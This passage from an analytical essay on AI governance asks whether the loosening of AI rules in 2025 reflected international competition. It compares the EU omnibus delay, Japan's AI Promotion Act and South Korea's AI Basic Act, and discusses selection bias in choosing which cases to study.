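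Defenders of the loosening argue that the earlier rules were premature or badly made. According to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, Draghi suggested pausing the AI Act until the threats from AI were clearer. In *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, The App Association, an industry group, calls on governments to apply existing laws to harm caused by AI and warns that strict new rules would drive away capital and talent. The R Street Institute warns that industry may steer AI safety rules to its own advantage. In *The Washington Effect*, Barczentewicz asks whether only outside pressure can break the ties between EU officials and entrenched interests.

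If these critics are right, each government had good reason to loosen its rules even if the others stayed strict, and there was no race. The omnibus is their best evidence, because the EU had set a date for the high-risk rules before the standards existed. Colorado's governor also had doubts about his state's law when he signed it. Biden's order fits their argument poorly, because Trump's task force later demanded reports from the same industry.

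Another objection to the claim that existing law is enough is that victims often cannot get the technical evidence they need, a problem the AI Liability Directive was meant to solve. Regulatory capture can weaken rules as well as shape strict ones. Large AI companies that might have helped write strict laws also asked Washington to remove the ones states had passed.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea also want AI investment and worry about falling behind larger rivals. If competition were the main cause of the 2025 loosening, we would expect both to have loosened their AI policies too.

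Japan did so in one sense. In early 2024 its governing party and a Cabinet Office team both recommended new rules for large general-purpose models. According to Bird & Bird's *Japan's New AI Act*, policymakers first considered following the EU but changed their minds because businesses and government leaders were concerned about innovation. In May 2025 parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which contains no penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes the law as a response to low AI use and investment that avoids strict rules in order to encourage companies.

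CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* supports the mixed explanation unusually directly. Its author, Hiroki Habuka, writes that Trump's repeal "set a clear and early precedent" for Japan's change of policy. He also gives domestic reasons, including the governing party's loss of its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious laws hard to pass.

The dates Habuka gives weaken the American part of his explanation. The government's expert group had already rejected rules aimed only at large models in its draft report, which it published for comment before DeepSeek caused international alarm in January 2025. Officials had therefore probably chosen their direction before Trump signed the revocation, although they may have expected it.

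White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* argues that Japan's AI Act made no major change, because the country had long relied on voluntary guidelines. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* adds that Japan amends sector-specific laws when it wants binding rules. Both are right that the Act did not remove existing protections. But Japan did drop its plan to regulate the largest models, so it is a case of non-adoption, much like Britain's.

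South Korea passed a binding law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, a month after Trump's election. Companies pressed for more time, and one lawmaker proposed waiting until 2029. In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply (Lee 2026, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). The science ministry still refused to suspend the law's duties (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The law took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government suspended fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year (Yoo 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*).

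South Korea's law is also mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and lawmakers describe 80% to 90% of it as promoting industry. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes the ministry as wanting the suspension of fines to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min adds that the safety duties for the most powerful models start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. South Korea kept its rules but chose to enforce them less, which is harder to see than a repeal but can have much the same effect while it lasts.

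Lee reports that South Korea suspended the fines partly because even the EU had struggled to apply its AI Act on time. South Korea may have been learning from the EU instead of competing with it, since the EU's difficulties suggested that South Korea might not be ready either. The ministry was not copying the omnibus, because it raised the idea of a grace period in September 2025 and set the one-year minimum on 12 November, a week before the Commission proposed its own delay. In May, Csernatoni (2025) had warned in *The EU’s AI Power Play* that the EU's retreat would weaken its influence over other countries' rules, and the South Korean example does support that warning.

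In July 2026 South Korea brought in amendments instructing public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Companies were still unsure which systems counted as "high-impact", the law's version of high-risk. The government could begin to impose fines in January 2027 at the earliest, and another extension would make South Korea look much more like Japan.

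So far, similar pressure has led one country to drop its planned rules and the other to adopt rules it barely enforces. South Korea has a much smaller market than the EU, so it should have found it harder to be strict alone. It went ahead with the law anyway, which counts against the idea that competition left governments no choice, but neither country was willing to impose serious penalties.

### The problem of selection

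The table includes these six decisions because each loosened AI policy or tried to. A list chosen this way can look like a race even if no government responds to any other. Suppose 20 governments each make one decision about AI rules in a year, and each has a 30% chance of loosening them whatever the others do. About six will loosen their rules. A researcher who studies only those six will find that they all loosened their rules in the same year. The six will probably have used similar arguments too, because politicians who want lighter rules tend to talk about growth and innovation.

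Including the omitted decisions changes the comparison. In the same year, the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect, and California and New York adopted laws on frontier models. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025), Bradford argued that Washington was becoming the exception among large democracies. She pointed to South Korea's law and to work on AI laws in Australia, Brazil, Canada and India. But she wrote three months before the Commission proposed the omnibus, and governments may drop laws they are working on, as Britain did. Her list is better evidence of governments' intentions than of their actions, but it shows that lighter rules were not the only option they were considering.

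The choice of cases affects some tests more than others. Trump's 2023 promise of the revocation is a fact whichever other countries the table includes. The comparison between governments is more sensitive to the choice, because adding South Korea or California makes competition look weaker, while adding Japan makes it look stronger.

The bias can also hide competition between governments. A government that expects a rule to drive companies elsewhere may never draft one, which leaves no bill to postpone and no date to compare with other countries' dates. Britain's and Japan's retreats are visible only because officials had already announced their plans. Lists of the laws that governments weakened or passed would not reveal this kind of competition. Researchers would have to ask officials in countries without AI laws why they never proposed one.
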